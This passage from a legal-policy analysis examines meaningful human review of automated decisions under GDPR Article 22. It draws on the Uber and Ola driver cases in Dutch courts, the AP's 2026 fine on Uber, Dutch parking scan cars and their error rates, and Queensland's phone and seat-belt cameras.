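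The Amsterdam District Court ruled against the drivers in March 2021. Van Helden (2021) noted in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* that there was little case law on the subject at the time. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Uber won because the drivers did not contest its statement that its risk team took the final decision after receiving a signal from the software. In Dutch civil procedure, a court treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore concluded that the decisions were not fully automated and that the drivers had no right to information about the algorithm's logic.

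Gellert and colleagues called the case clear-cut because a whole team had made the decisions. That was too generous to Uber, because it had described a proper procedure to the court but nobody had tested whether the team followed it.

Shortly before, Uber had itself lost a case by failing to respond, and a Dutch court ordered it to reinstate six drivers. In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he was puzzled because he had warned Uber that he would take legal action. We learn equally little from that judgment about how Uber's review worked.

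### What Uber could not show on appeal

The four drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the ruling for three of them. Much depended on the burden of proof, and Zwenne (2024), in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*, quotes the relevant passages. The drivers had to claim, and if necessary prove, that Uber had relied solely on automated processing. But Uber had to support its denial in more detail than a defendant normally would, because it held most of the information about any human involvement. This seems fair, since a driver who receives a message in an app cannot know how long two people in Kraków spent on his case.

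The court could have gone further. Three weeks earlier, in a case about Facebook, the Amsterdam District Court had held that the GDPR places the burden on the company to prove that its processing is lawful. The Court of Appeal left the burden with the drivers, but it no longer accepted a general description of the review as an answer. Uber had not provided:

- examples or figures of drivers whom the risk team had contacted after a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided on the basis of a conversation, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*;
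- the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees, a gap that TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes from the judgment;
- an explanation of how human judgement had influenced the decisions; or
- evidence that it had contacted the three drivers or otherwise let them give their side.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act", a phrase close to the "token gesture" in the 2018 guidelines. The closures therefore counted as automated individual decisions. They had a legal effect, because Uber had ended its agreements with the drivers, and they significantly affected the drivers, who could no longer work through the app.

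The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and nobody disputed this. According to BDK Advokati, the court found that the interview made real human intervention plausible enough. TaxiPoint, which relied heavily on the drivers' side, reported that Uber had "robo-fired" all four, but the court accepted this for only three.

The interview understandably impressed the court, because a driver can tell reviewers things the data doesn't show. The driver in the bridge example could have explained the detour in one sentence, but the reviewers could not have learned the reason from the route alone. Still, an interview proves only that a reviewer had the chance to learn something new, and the reviewer can listen and then do what the software suggested anyway. For the other three files, the court found that Uber had not backed up its claim of human review, not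 that nobody in Kraków had studied them. A company that had kept proper records of its reviews might have won.

Uber told TechCrunch it was disappointed that the court had failed to recognise its "robust processes", which it said included meaningful human review. It added that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers whom it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

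### Interviewed, and therefore not entitled to an explanation

The Court of Appeal held that the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. The three drivers Uber had not interviewed could therefore demand an explanation of the software that had raised the suspicion, but the fourth could not, because Uber had interviewed him.

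Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticised this narrow reading, arguing that people also need an explanation when an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for such an explanation in 2020, even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš conceded that the wording of the GDPR is unclear and that the court's reading was understandable. That reading gives companies a second reason to involve a person, besides avoiding the prohibition, since even a fairly modest human review can let them avoid explaining the software.

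The three successful drivers were entitled to know which factors went into the decision and how much weight these had, at an aggregate level. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. The court thought these concerns could not justify withholding everything.

According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, by the drivers' union ADCU, Uber then told two of the drivers more about the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the software. In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) confirms the €584,000 penalty, with another €4,000 due for each further day. The judge suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding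 information to avoid revealing details of its business model.

### Prices, ratings and Ola's fraud score

Drivers had also sued Ola, a competitor with a similar app. When Ola's software classified a ride as invalid, it automatically deducted money from the driver's earnings. In March 2021, the District Court held that these deductions were automated decisions with a significant effect, because they affected the driver's rights under the contract. The court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role, so that drivers could check whether the deductions were correct. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a European court had ordered such an explanation. Drivers also challenged Ola's earnings profiles, Ola's allocation of trips and Uber's matching of drivers with passengers, but the court found no proof that any of these had a significant effect.

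The Court of Appeal took a broader view in two further judgments in April 2023. Ola's software gave each driver a fraud probability score, expressed internally as "suspicious" or "not suspicious". The court treated the score itself as the automated decision, regardless of what a person might later decide based on it. Whether Ola took further measures depended on the score, and a bad score was a serious accusation that could lead to the driver being reported to the taxi regulator and losing their licence to operate. The CJEU reasoned similarly about SCHUFA's credit scores eight months later.

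It also differs from the AP's view that a flag on a tax return has no significant effect in itself. Ola could say that its score, too, only led someone to look. The difference seems to be that a flagged tax return might contain a mistake, whereas the company has begun to regard a "suspicious" driver as a fraudster.

The court classed Uber's pricing of rides, allocation of rides and calculation of average ratings as automated decisions. Each price has a small effect, but the court considered the whole series because the prices together determine what a driver can earn. Uber argued that passengers give the ratings and it only calculates the average. The court replied that, according to Uber's own privacy statement, a low average could be a reason for deactivation.

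These findings have led to a much larger claim, a Dutch class action on behalf of drivers in seven countries. In it, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human involvement. The foundation wants Uber to stop and to pay compensation. A reviewer in Kraków would not solve this problem, because nobody can approve the price of every ride while the passenger waits. If the claim succeeds, Uber will have to rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 or set prices differently.

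### The French complaint and the fine of 2026

The AP's case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 other Uber drivers. The AP led the investigation because of Uber's head office in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to two fines, one of €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly and one of €290 million for transferring their data to the United States.

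On 21 August 2026, the AP announced a third fine, of €824,990,000, for conduct between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) summarises the central finding. Uber temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low ratings. The AP considered all of these deactivations to be automated individual decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

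The list does not include permanent closures for fraud, which were the subject of the 2023 appeal. In that case, Uber had a human review but could not prove that it was real. In the AP's case, there was no review to assess, because the block took effect before anyone had looked at the suspicion. Even an excellent team in Kraków would not have changed that. *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) quotes a statement by Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, that "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

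The lost income made the effect significant. A driver who normally makes €150 a day would lose €450 during a three-day block, which is more than four times the fine in the bus lane example. Lifting the block does not restore that income.

The AP found that Uber committed a second infringement by not sufficiently informing drivers about the automated decisions. The GDPR requires a company that makes such decisions to say so and to give meaningful information about their logic and likely consequences. PPC Land understood the AP to mean that telling a driver about the deactivation is not enough. A general line in a privacy notice, such as the one Uber had at the time, presumably isn't enough either.

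The AP could fine Uber up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was almost €1.8 billion. The AP imposed a little under half of that.

According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, neither the AP nor Uber had published the full decision when the fine became known. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how the AP established that no human was involved in the suspensions, or whether Uber tried to rely on an exception, such as the one for decisions necessary for a contract.

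### Uber's defence

Uber called the fine disproportionate and disputed some of the facts. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate these accounts without human review. It denied the AP's finding on low ratings, saying it had never automated permanent deactivation decisions. It also said that few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe because of low ratings in 2021. It said its current policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. The AP accepts that the infringements have ended.

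The argument about brevity is the most interesting legally. Making it means conceding that software blocked people, so it can succeed only if a short block is not a significant effect. A ten-minute block at a quiet time probably isn't significant, but a weekend-long block probably is, at least for someone who depends on the app. Blocks could be "usually brief" even if a few lasted for weeks, and those few would still be a problem under Article 22.

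The dispute about low ratings is simpler because it is about what happened. Uber's records should show whether an employee decided to close those accounts. Its public statements are not entirely consistent. Gore-Langton reported Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. That wording may be a journalist's paraphrase, so it is weak evidence.

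The €825 million fine covers a period from 2018 to 2022 and includes the temporary blocks, while the 126 drivers are only those removed for one reason in one year. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million per driver, which sounds absurd but leaves out everyone else affected. The AP has not published how many drivers the temporary blocks affected. Uber's argument about the number of drivers would be much weaker if there were tens of thousands, but a good one if there were a few hundred.

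PPC Land reported that Uber had appealed at once, while The Next Web wrote that Uber had not said when it would. A final outcome could take years, since Uber is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. An authority that imposes a fine normally has to prove the infringement, so the AP may not be able to rely only on gaps in Uber's evidence, which were enough for the three drivers in 2023. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

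### A directive that requires a human decision

The EU has since adopted a stricter rule in the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a platform. The worker does not have to show that the effect is significant, and the platform cannot rely on a contract or on consent to let software decide. Under this rule, Uber could not defend an automated suspension by arguing that it was brief.

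The directive also requires the platform to give written reasons for a suspension or termination no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

Uber drivers' rights under the directive depend partly on their employment status. According to *The EU Platform Work Directive* (Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri, 2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in January 2026 that Uber drivers are independent contractors. The requirement of a human decision also covers the self-employed. However, the right to a review excludes "business users" as defined in an older EU regulation on online platforms, and an independent driver who sells rides to consumers may well be one. That regulation has its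 own rules on reasons and complaints. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, so a driver's rights also depend on what her country has enacted.

The directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them, but a driver still cannot see who looked at her file. If she claims that an employee merely clicked "confirm", a court will need the same sort of evidence that Uber failed to provide in 2023. Records of what the employee saw, how long the review took and how often reviewers reject a flag would be a good start.

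Some suspensions are also hard to delay. Uber asks drivers to take a selfie and uses facial recognition to check their identity. If the face does not match, a stranger may be about to pick up a passenger, and waiting for an employee to approve the block might take too long. The directive makes no explicit exception for urgency, so a platform would need staff who can check the picture within minutes, at any hour. An apparent detour that added €6 to a fare is less urgent, because the driver can keep working while someone asks him about the route.

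## Dutch parking scan cars: a human approves every fine and many are still wrong

Dutch municipalities use cars with roof cameras to check whether drivers have paid for parking. Software reads the number plates, and a reviewer takes seconds to judge photographs of each vehicle whose driver seems not to have paid. In Uber's case, the courts had to work out whether a person had taken part at all, but here a person decides on every fine in all nine municipalities that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) questioned. Even so, more than a tenth of the fines are wrong, according to the AP's *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026).

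The AP wrote to ten municipalities in late 2024, and nine of them used scan cars and completed its questionnaire. It also spoke to suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group. It did not name the municipalities, because it was studying the practice, not investigating violations.

### From number plate to fine

People who park on the street in a Dutch city centre usually pay a municipal parking tax. The fine for not paying it is legally an additional tax assessment, made up of the unpaid tax and the costs of enforcement. National rules capped those costs at €78.80 for 2025, so someone who failed to pay €1.80 would owe at most €80.60. Municipalities may not profit from these assessments.

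Suppose a florist stops her van outside a church to unload wedding flowers. She does not pay for parking, because loading and unloading are exempt. A scan car passes. One supplier told the AP that such a car can check 1,200 vehicles an hour. The scan car's driver switches the cameras on and off with paddles on the steering wheel, because they would otherwise photograph oncoming traffic too.

Software reads the van's plate, blurs any passers-by and looks up the plate in the National Parking Register, a database of permits and payments run by the vehicle authority RDW. If the register shows a valid permit or payment, the system deletes the data and the photographs. The register shows neither for the florist, so the system flags the van and sends the plate and photographs to the municipality or its parking company.

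The reviewer sits in a closed office and is not allowed to work from home, because the images are confidential. Her screen shows several photographs and the software's reading of the plate. It often also shows the vehicle's earlier parking sessions and fines, and its registered colour and model, which help her notice a misread plate. She must choose between a fine and no fine, and she imposes a fine by pressing a button in the software. The florist is inside the church, so the photographs show the van with its doors shut and nobody near it, and the reviewer imposes the fine.

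Legally, the municipality has made this decision, but in six of the nine municipalities a private parking company does the checking, collects the money and handles the objections.

### Remote, hybrid and on-site review

The AP found three ways of organising the human review:

| Review model | Municipalities | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Fully remote | 4 | Photographs and the plate, often with registration data and the vehicle's history |
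| Hybrid | 3 | The same, and an officer visits the vehicle if the reviewer is in doubt |
| Always on site | 2 | The vehicle and its surroundings, and the parking register a second time |

These counts are approximate. An appendix to the same study lists five municipalities as fully remote, four as sending an officer when a case is unclear, and none as always sending one.

The Hague uses the hybrid model. According to Gemeente Den Haag's *Werkprotocol Fiscaal Handhaven* (2022), the city had five scan cars and about twenty scooters for follow-up visits. Reviewers sorted cases into those that met all the criteria for a fine, those that did not meet them straight away, and exceptions that should get no fine. If a case was unclear, an officer rode to the vehicle and checked whether it met the conditions at that moment. At certain charging spaces, the reviewer also has to look for a charging cable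 in the photograph. A car that is plugged in owes parking tax, but one that is not plugged in commits a traffic offence, and a court would annul a parking tax assessment for that car.

An officer on a scooter might see the florist unloading her van. If the van has already gone, she avoids a wrong fine, but some drivers who deserve a fine will also leave before the officer arrives. That seems an acceptable trade-off. A fully remote reviewer who has doubts can only look at the same photographs again.

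The AP recommends sending officers more often, but it did not compare error rates between the three models, so we do not know how many wrong fines on-site checks prevent. The broadcaster NOS asked the four largest cities what share of objections they upheld. According to Linda.nl, The Hague upheld 37 percent, Amsterdam 66 percent, and Utrecht and Rotterdam 75 percent each. The Hague's low figure could mean that its scooters prevent mistakes, or that its officials judge objections more strictly.

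### Three seconds per image

Employers set no time limit for the review. The AP cites a report by the Amsterdam broadcaster AT5 that reviewers get through tens of images a minute. That means at least twenty, or at most three seconds per image. Reviewers would therefore spend up to three seconds on a fine if they look at one image per case, and up to nine if they look at three. This is only a rough guide, because the figure comes from a journalist and may not hold for every municipality.

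Arno Lodder, a professor of internet law in Amsterdam, doubted that the city reviewed every case and suspected that it took samples, according to Securitymanagement.nl. A lawyer for Parkeerwekker, a company that had looked into the scan cars, also thought it unlikely that officials judged thousands of photographs a day by hand. But at twenty images a minute, one person can get through 1,200 an hour, as many as the scan car itself. A small team could easily look at every flag if it spent only a few seconds on each.

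Giving reviewers more time would not cost much. At 4 million fines a year, one minute for each would take about 67,000 hours, or about 42 full-time jobs for the whole country. If an hour of work costs €45, that is 75 cents per fine. Flags that reviewers reject would add to the total, but it would still be small compared with the €78.80 that a municipality may charge. But extra time helps only if the photographs contain the answer. In the florist's case they showed closed doors, and looking at them for longer would not have helped the reviewer.

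### 1,000 scans, 11 fines and 2 mistakes

The AP estimated that at least 40 municipalities use scan cars, and that in one year these lead to:

- 250 to 375 million scans;
- 3 to 5 million fines;
- 500,000 to 750,000 objections; and
- 300,000 to 450,000 objections that municipalities uphold.

These figures are extrapolations, except for the number of scans, which comes from desk research. The AP scaled up its survey figures by population to the 40 largest municipalities, with a margin of about 20 percent. This method is crude because municipalities use the cars very differently. In two of the four largest cities, the yearly number of fines equalled 55 and 80 percent of the population. In five medium-sized cities, it ranged from 5 to about 40 percent.

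By these estimates, about 60 percent of objections succeed, and roughly a tenth of all fines are successfully challenged. The AP expects the real share of wrong fines to be higher because some people pay a wrong fine without objecting.

The AP illustrated this with average figures from the nine municipalities. Every 1,000 scans led to 11 fines, 2 objections and 1 upheld objection. The AP then assumed that one more person was wrongly fined but did not object, which would make 2 of the 11 fines wrong.

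There are two ways to express this error. The false positive rate is the share of properly parked vehicles that receive a fine. If the system misses no violators, 991 of the 1,000 vehicles were properly parked and 2 of them received a fine, which is 0.2 percent. The false discovery rate is the share of imposed fines that were wrong:

false discovery rate = wrong fines / (wrong fines + correct fines) = 2 / (2 + 9) = 18 percent

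The AP gives 15 percent and does not explain the difference. It probably switched to its national estimate of one fine per 75 scans, or about 13.3 fines per 1,000 scans. Two wrong fines out of 13.3 is 15 percent. Its calculation for 370 million scans a year gives the same percentage, with about 750,000 wrong fines out of almost 5 million.

The 0.2 percent is low because almost everyone in the calculation has paid, so a municipality that looks only at that number will think its system is nearly flawless. In the bus lane example, a similar imbalance meant that a third of the flags were wrong before review. The 15 or 18 percent in the scan car example is the error rate after review.

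The AP did not report the override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject. Without it, we can't tell whether reviewers prevent many wrong fines, despite missing some, or hardly any. Some municipalities could probably work out the rate, because the AP's examples of what they can require their parking company to report include how many follow-ups it takes to produce one fine.

The 18 percent also depends heavily on the assumed second mistake. Without it, the rate would be 1 in 11, or 9 percent. If two wrongly fined people did not object, instead of one, it would be 27 percent. The rate could also be too high, because municipalities can cancel legally correct fines, for example out of leniency towards someone who mistyped one letter of her plate. The AP noted that a few municipalities had counted fines they cancelled for other reasons among the upheld objections.

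A municipality can learn more by checking a random sample of uncontested fines, as the AP suggests. In the example, 9 of the 11 fines are uncontested, and 1 of those 9 is wrong. If a municipality checked 500 uncontested fines and found about 55 mistakes, it would know that the assumption was right for its own streets.

None of this shows that scan cars make mistakes at a higher rate than officers on foot. The AP concludes that scan cars are sharply increasing the share of wrong fines, but the data do not support that. The AP itself wrote that it could not say how far scan cars had increased wrong fines, because the municipalities' data were incomplete. The number of wrong fines has presumably risen, because the cars check so many more vehicles, but the share could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

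### What the photographs leave out

A person approved every one of the incorrect fines reported in DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026), although the headline attributes the errors to technology. The plate readers are usually accurate. Most of the mistakes the AP describes happen because an important fact is missing from both the register and the photographs.

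Unloading is the simplest case. An officer on foot can walk around the florist's van, wait a moment and speak to her when she comes out, whereas the scan car takes a few still images as it drives by. Drivers waiting for a passenger have the same problem.

The system works worse for disabled drivers. The Dutch disability parking card is a piece of paper behind the windscreen. It belongs to a person, who may travel in a different car every day, so the register does not automatically link it to a number plate. If the reviewer does not spot the card in the photographs, the holder gets a fine. The rules for card holders also differ between municipalities, and some cards expire while the holder is waiting for a medical examination. Since 2024, holders have been able to link their card to up to three plates in an app called Parken Plus, but they need the government's digital login, so the app is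 least useful to people who already struggle with digital services.

The register is sometimes wrong, for example because a payment may show up hours late if a computer system is down for an update. Some parking companies therefore do what the AP calls a night run, in which software looks up each plate again overnight, before the fine goes out. This takes little effort and catches mistakes that no reviewer could see. Breda Council's *Parking checks by scan cars* describes another allowance for delay, which gives drivers ten minutes to pay after the scan car has photographed their plate.

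The software can also misread plates. A small dent may make one letter look like another, so that another car's owner is fined for parking on a street where she has never been. A reviewer should be able to catch the error by comparing the car's colour and model with those registered to the plate, unless the two cars look alike. The AP warned that automation bias, which researchers have also studied in experiments, can make reviewers overlook such misreadings. Reviewers may also fail to notice that they have too little information to decide.

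Other fines are legally correct but go to people who thought they had paid. In Zwolle, a man with two cars and one resident's permit was fined €81 on each of two consecutive days because the permit was not active for the car he had parked. Gemeente.nu's *Vergunninghouder moet zelf juiste kenteken activeren* (2026) reports the court's view that permit holders must activate the right plate themselves. In Groningen, businesses can link up to five plates to a parking account, and those who forget to select the right one are fined €82. According to OOG Groningen's *Geen actie uit Stadhuis tegen ‘vinkjesboete’* (2026), the city declined to change the system, arguing that many of these businesses had chosen not to buy a second permit. A reviewer cannot prevent these fines, because they follow from the rule.

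### Nine fines for one mistake

Officers on foot used to leave tickets under the windscreen wiper, so drivers found them the same day. A scan car may pass daily, but the letter with the fine takes several days to arrive. Some people get the notice only in an online government inbox. NOS found in 2025 that they were twice as likely to get a payment reminder. The National Ombudsman wants municipalities to send all parking fines by post.

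In the meantime, the fines add up. The AP describes someone who received nine wrong fines and a wheel clamp after reporting a new number plate to the municipality, which failed to store it properly. At about €80 each, the fines come to about €720.

Nine careful reviewers might have approved all nine fines, because each time the plate really was missing from the register. The mistake only becomes visible when someone looks at the fines together. This is why the AP recommends circuit breakers, automatic limits that stop further fines or alert a member of staff. Five of the nine municipalities had something of the kind in January 2025:

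- One allowed three fines per two weeks and then investigated.
- One allowed one fine per day.
- One allowed one fine per 24 hours in the same place, followed by three days without any. After that it could fine the vehicle daily, but staff would contact the owner.
- One alerted its staff at the third fine, and they then followed a special procedure.
- One allowed one fine per 24 hours in the same place and five per day in total, with separate alerts for permit holders who collected several.

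Three municipalities had no limit, and one of them considered citizens responsible for getting in touch. The last one spoke of a "human measure" but gave no number.

If the scan car passes every day and the first letter arrives on the sixth day, a driver could already have six fines, or €480, under a limit of one fine per day. That limit therefore does little against a mistake that repeats daily. With a limit of three fines per two weeks, the total would be €240. The AP was most critical of the limit of five per day, because a driver could get fifteen fines in less than three days and have to pay them within two weeks.

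With a strict limit, a driver who knows about it could collect three fines and then park for free until the two weeks are over. Contacting the owner mostly prevents this, because someone whose new plate was never stored will explain the problem, and the municipality can go on fining someone who refuses to pay.

### Objecting to a parking fine

The florist has six weeks under the General Administrative Law Act to file an objection with the municipality, online or by post. The municipality may let its parking company decide on the objection, even if that company imposed the fine. If her objection is rejected, she can go to an administrative court and then to a higher court. If she wins at any stage, the municipality cancels the fine and refunds what she has paid, as interior minister Heerma (2026) explained to parliament in *beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)*.

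Some objections are insincere. Gemeente.nu's *Bezwaar tegen parkeerboete bewust naar verkeerde gemeente gestuurd* (2026) reports on a driver fined by the city of Haarlem, whose legal adviser sent the objection to the city of Almere instead. The court thought the adviser had probably done this on purpose to make the objection harder to handle, and it rejected the driver's appeal.

People need to know what a fine is based on to object to it effectively. In January 2025, none of the nine municipalities mentioned the scan car in the notice, and only one told recipients that they could see the photographs. The AP wants notices to explain how the municipality established that someone had not paid and what part a human played, and wants the photographs to be easy to get. If someone is fined because their plate resembles another car's dented one, a photograph is enough to show the mistake, because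 the car in it isn't theirs. A photograph would help the florist less than a copy of the order for the wedding flowers. People also have general rights to an explanation and to contest a decision, which apply well beyond parking.

She may have to pay before her objection is decided. The AP recorded payment periods of 14 to 30 days, so the bill is due before the six-week objection period ends. An objection suspended the duty to pay in only two of the nine municipalities, though a few others introduced this during 2025.

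The minimum of 14 days comes from a 1990 tax collection law. When parliament debated it in 1989, some members expected such assessments to go mainly or only to businesses, and the period has hardly changed since. A driver who gets an ordinary traffic fine has eight weeks.

Paying late can be expensive. One of the four largest cities may clamp a car with more than five unpaid fines. The owner then has 24 hours to pay all of them, plus €158 to remove the clamp, and cannot pay in instalments. After that, the city tows the car for another €461. The AP calculated that someone who gets five fines in one day could owe about €1,000 within three weeks. However, the city's rule requires a sixth fine before clamping, which would bring the total closer to €1,100.

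If six in ten objections succeed, most people who object are contesting a fine that the municipality should not have imposed, or at least ends up dropping. It seems fairer to let them wait for the decision before paying, even though this gives people a reason to object merely to gain time.

The procedure also shifts work from the municipality to drivers. If each objection takes half an hour to write, drivers spend at least 250,000 hours a year writing them, almost four times the 67,000 hours it would take to review every fine for one minute.

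### Is a quick click enough for Article 22?

A parking fine has a legal effect, so it is an automated individual decision unless the human review counts as meaningful intervention. The AP's study did not settle whether it does. Its GDPR section deals mainly with data protection officers and impact assessments, which three of the nine municipalities did not supply.

On-site review passes easily because the officer looks up the plate again, sees the vehicle and its surroundings, and decides on the spot. The hybrid model probably passes too, if reviewers send someone when they are in doubt. A reviewer who handles twenty images a minute and calls for a scooter once a month does not have that option in practice.

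Fully remote review is the difficult one to assess. The reviewer has the authority to refuse a fine, and her screen often shows information that the plate reader did not use, such as the colour of the car. Most cases are also arguably simple, because a trained person can confirm in three seconds that a car stood in a paid zone and nobody had paid for it.

But the software had already established that nobody had paid. A human reviewer adds something by noticing the open tailgate, the card behind the windscreen or the wrong model of car, and that requires a longer look at the photographs. If the photographs don't show such a detail, the reviewer can't know about it either. She is like the conscientious employee in the bus lane example, who could catch a misread plate but could not have known about the ambulance.

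More than a tenth of the approved fines turn out to be wrong, so the municipalities can hardly argue that reviewers approve nearly everything because the flags are accurate. If a municipality's reviewers took three seconds per case and rejected hardly anything, its review would look much more like a token gesture than a decision. To show otherwise, the municipality would need the sort of records that Uber could not produce.

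Failing the test would not necessarily make the fines unlawful, because Article 40 of the Dutch implementing act could still cover them if they involve no profiling. Looking up a plate in a register is probably not profiling, since it predicts nothing about the driver. This becomes less certain if the vehicle's earlier fines influence the outcome, for example if a reviewer gives the benefit of the doubt only to owners with a clean record.

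A municipality that relied on Article 40 would still need safeguards, including an objection procedure that can undo all the harm, as with automated tax assessments. A refund undoes the harm of an €80 fine for most people, but it does not make up for a week in which someone could not drive to work because the city had towed her car. Suspending payment during an objection would therefore matter even more if the human review turned out to be a formality.

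The AP mentions a 2018 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that Amsterdam's use of scan cars did not violate the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The ruling is not much help in judging how well anyone reviews the photographs.

### A local matter, according to the minister

On 9 April 2026, member of parliament Schilder (2026) asked in *Vragen van het lid Schilder (Groep Markuszower)* whether so many mistakes made a compulsory human check necessary before each fine. Heerma correctly replied in June that the municipalities in the study already had such a check, and that human review does not rule out mistakes. But he also pointed to the human check when explaining that the GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions, without discussing whether a check of a few seconds is enough.

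The minister declined to hold municipalities accountable. He wrote that local governments are responsible for parking taxes and their enforcement, and that he did not know which municipalities used scan cars. His officials had recommended this position in an internal note, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *beantwoording Kamervragen over inzet scanauto's door gemeenten* (2026), which describes scan cars as a local matter on which the cabinet should not pass judgment.

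This is consistent with the constitution but not very practical. The AP had found that municipalities have much the same problems but look for solutions separately and share little knowledge. Some mistakes had recurred for years despite repeated objections. A municipality that has never heard of night runs will not introduce them, and under the minister's answer nobody in the national government is responsible for telling it about them.

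Some municipalities are giving the cars more tasks. Rotterdam began a trial in September 2025 in which scan cars also detect vehicles parked on the pavement. Another municipality wanted to use them to find broken street lamps, which would have required cameras that point upwards and might film people in their flats. The AP wants a new risk assessment each time a municipality adds a task.

The AP has also tried to make scan car use more visible through the national Algorithm Register, where public authorities describe the algorithms they use. In December 2024 it wrote to the nine municipalities in its study, and a year later five of them still had no entry for their scan cars. The AP announced that it would check all municipalities with scan cars on 1 July 2026.

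Several register entries were last changed around that time. Maastricht changed its entry, the Algorithm Register's *Parking enforcement using a mobile scanning vehicle*, on 25 June 2026, Delft changed its own on 14 July, and Purmerend updated the Algorithm Register's *Parking control* in March. The AP had found no registration for any of the three when it compiled its study, so its pressure may have prompted them to register. But the register gives only the date of the last change, so it doesn't show when they first registered. The AP does not appear to have published the outcome of its check. In October, Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) still described registrations in general as incomplete.

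Maastricht's entry in the Algorithm Register states that there is "no fully automated decision-making". An image assessor looks at each flag and refers unclear cases to officers on the street. After repeated violations, the municipality may contact the owner. The register does not show how often any of this happens. The share of flags that assessors reject would be better evidence of human review than a statement that it takes place.

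## Phone and seat-belt cameras: AI filters images and people confirm offences

Software that detects a phone in a driver's hand has to interpret a photograph of someone in a moving car, whereas the software in a parking scan car only has to read a number plate and look it up in a register. The phone-detection software flags many innocent people, so authorities employ reviewers, who reject most of the flags. The Australian state of Queensland has published how many cases remain after each stage of review, which the AP's study of scan cars does not report.

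### From windscreen photograph to flag

Road Safety GB's *Drivers needlessly putting themselves at risk by not wearing a seatbelt* (2025) describes a typical system, made by Acusensus, that photographs the inside of the car through the windscreen. Queensland has used the company's cameras since July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. In such systems, image-recognition software called a classifier scores each photograph for how likely it is to show an offence. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags any photograph that scores above it.

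A lower threshold catches more offences but gives reviewers more work. Suppose 60 of 100,000 photographs show a driver using a phone. With a high threshold, the software might flag 35 of those drivers and 50 innocent ones. With a low threshold, it might flag 55 of them and 1,250 innocent drivers, who would all be fined if nobody checked. An authority can use the low threshold only if it has enough reviewers.

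Camera systems usually delete photographs that the software does not flag. In Western Australia the deletion is permanent, according to WA Government's *Caution notices*. This protects the privacy of the people photographed, but nobody can later count the offences the software missed. The same page said that an authorised adjudicator would review each flagged image three times. A newer page, WA Government's *Safety cameras*, mentions at least two independent adjudicators. Their independence probably matters more than their number, because a second reviewer who knows that a colleague has confirmed the offence may just agree.

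### Queensland's 208 million assessments

Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the figures for 2024, when the state had nine portable cameras and twelve lanes with fixed ones:

| Who filters | Cases received | Cases passed on | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 208.4 million assessments | 2.7 million | 98.7% |
| Staff of the camera company | 2.7 million | 137,000 | 95% |
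| Two employees of the Queensland Revenue Office | 137,000 | 114,000 fines | 17% |

The number of drivers was lower than 208.4 million, because the software can assess the same photograph once for a phone and once for a seat belt.

The software did almost all of the filtering by count, removing about 205.7 million assessments. People removed about 2.6 million, or 1.2 percent of the total, but those were the ones that could have led to a wrong fine. Only about 1 in 24 flags ended in a fine, an override rate of about 96 percent. The software reduced the number of remaining cases by a factor of 77, the company's staff by 20 and the Revenue Office by 1.2.

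The company's employees see images that the system has cropped to hide people's identities. According to the auditors, employees review so many images in order to check more of the software's output while its accuracy improves, which suggests that the threshold for flagging an image is deliberately low. An employee who rejects 19 out of 20 flags has little reason to trust the software blindly. Automation bias seems a greater danger at the Revenue Office, where five out of six cases end in a fine. Its employees still rejected about 23,000 cases, which strongly suggests that they don't approve cases without checking them.

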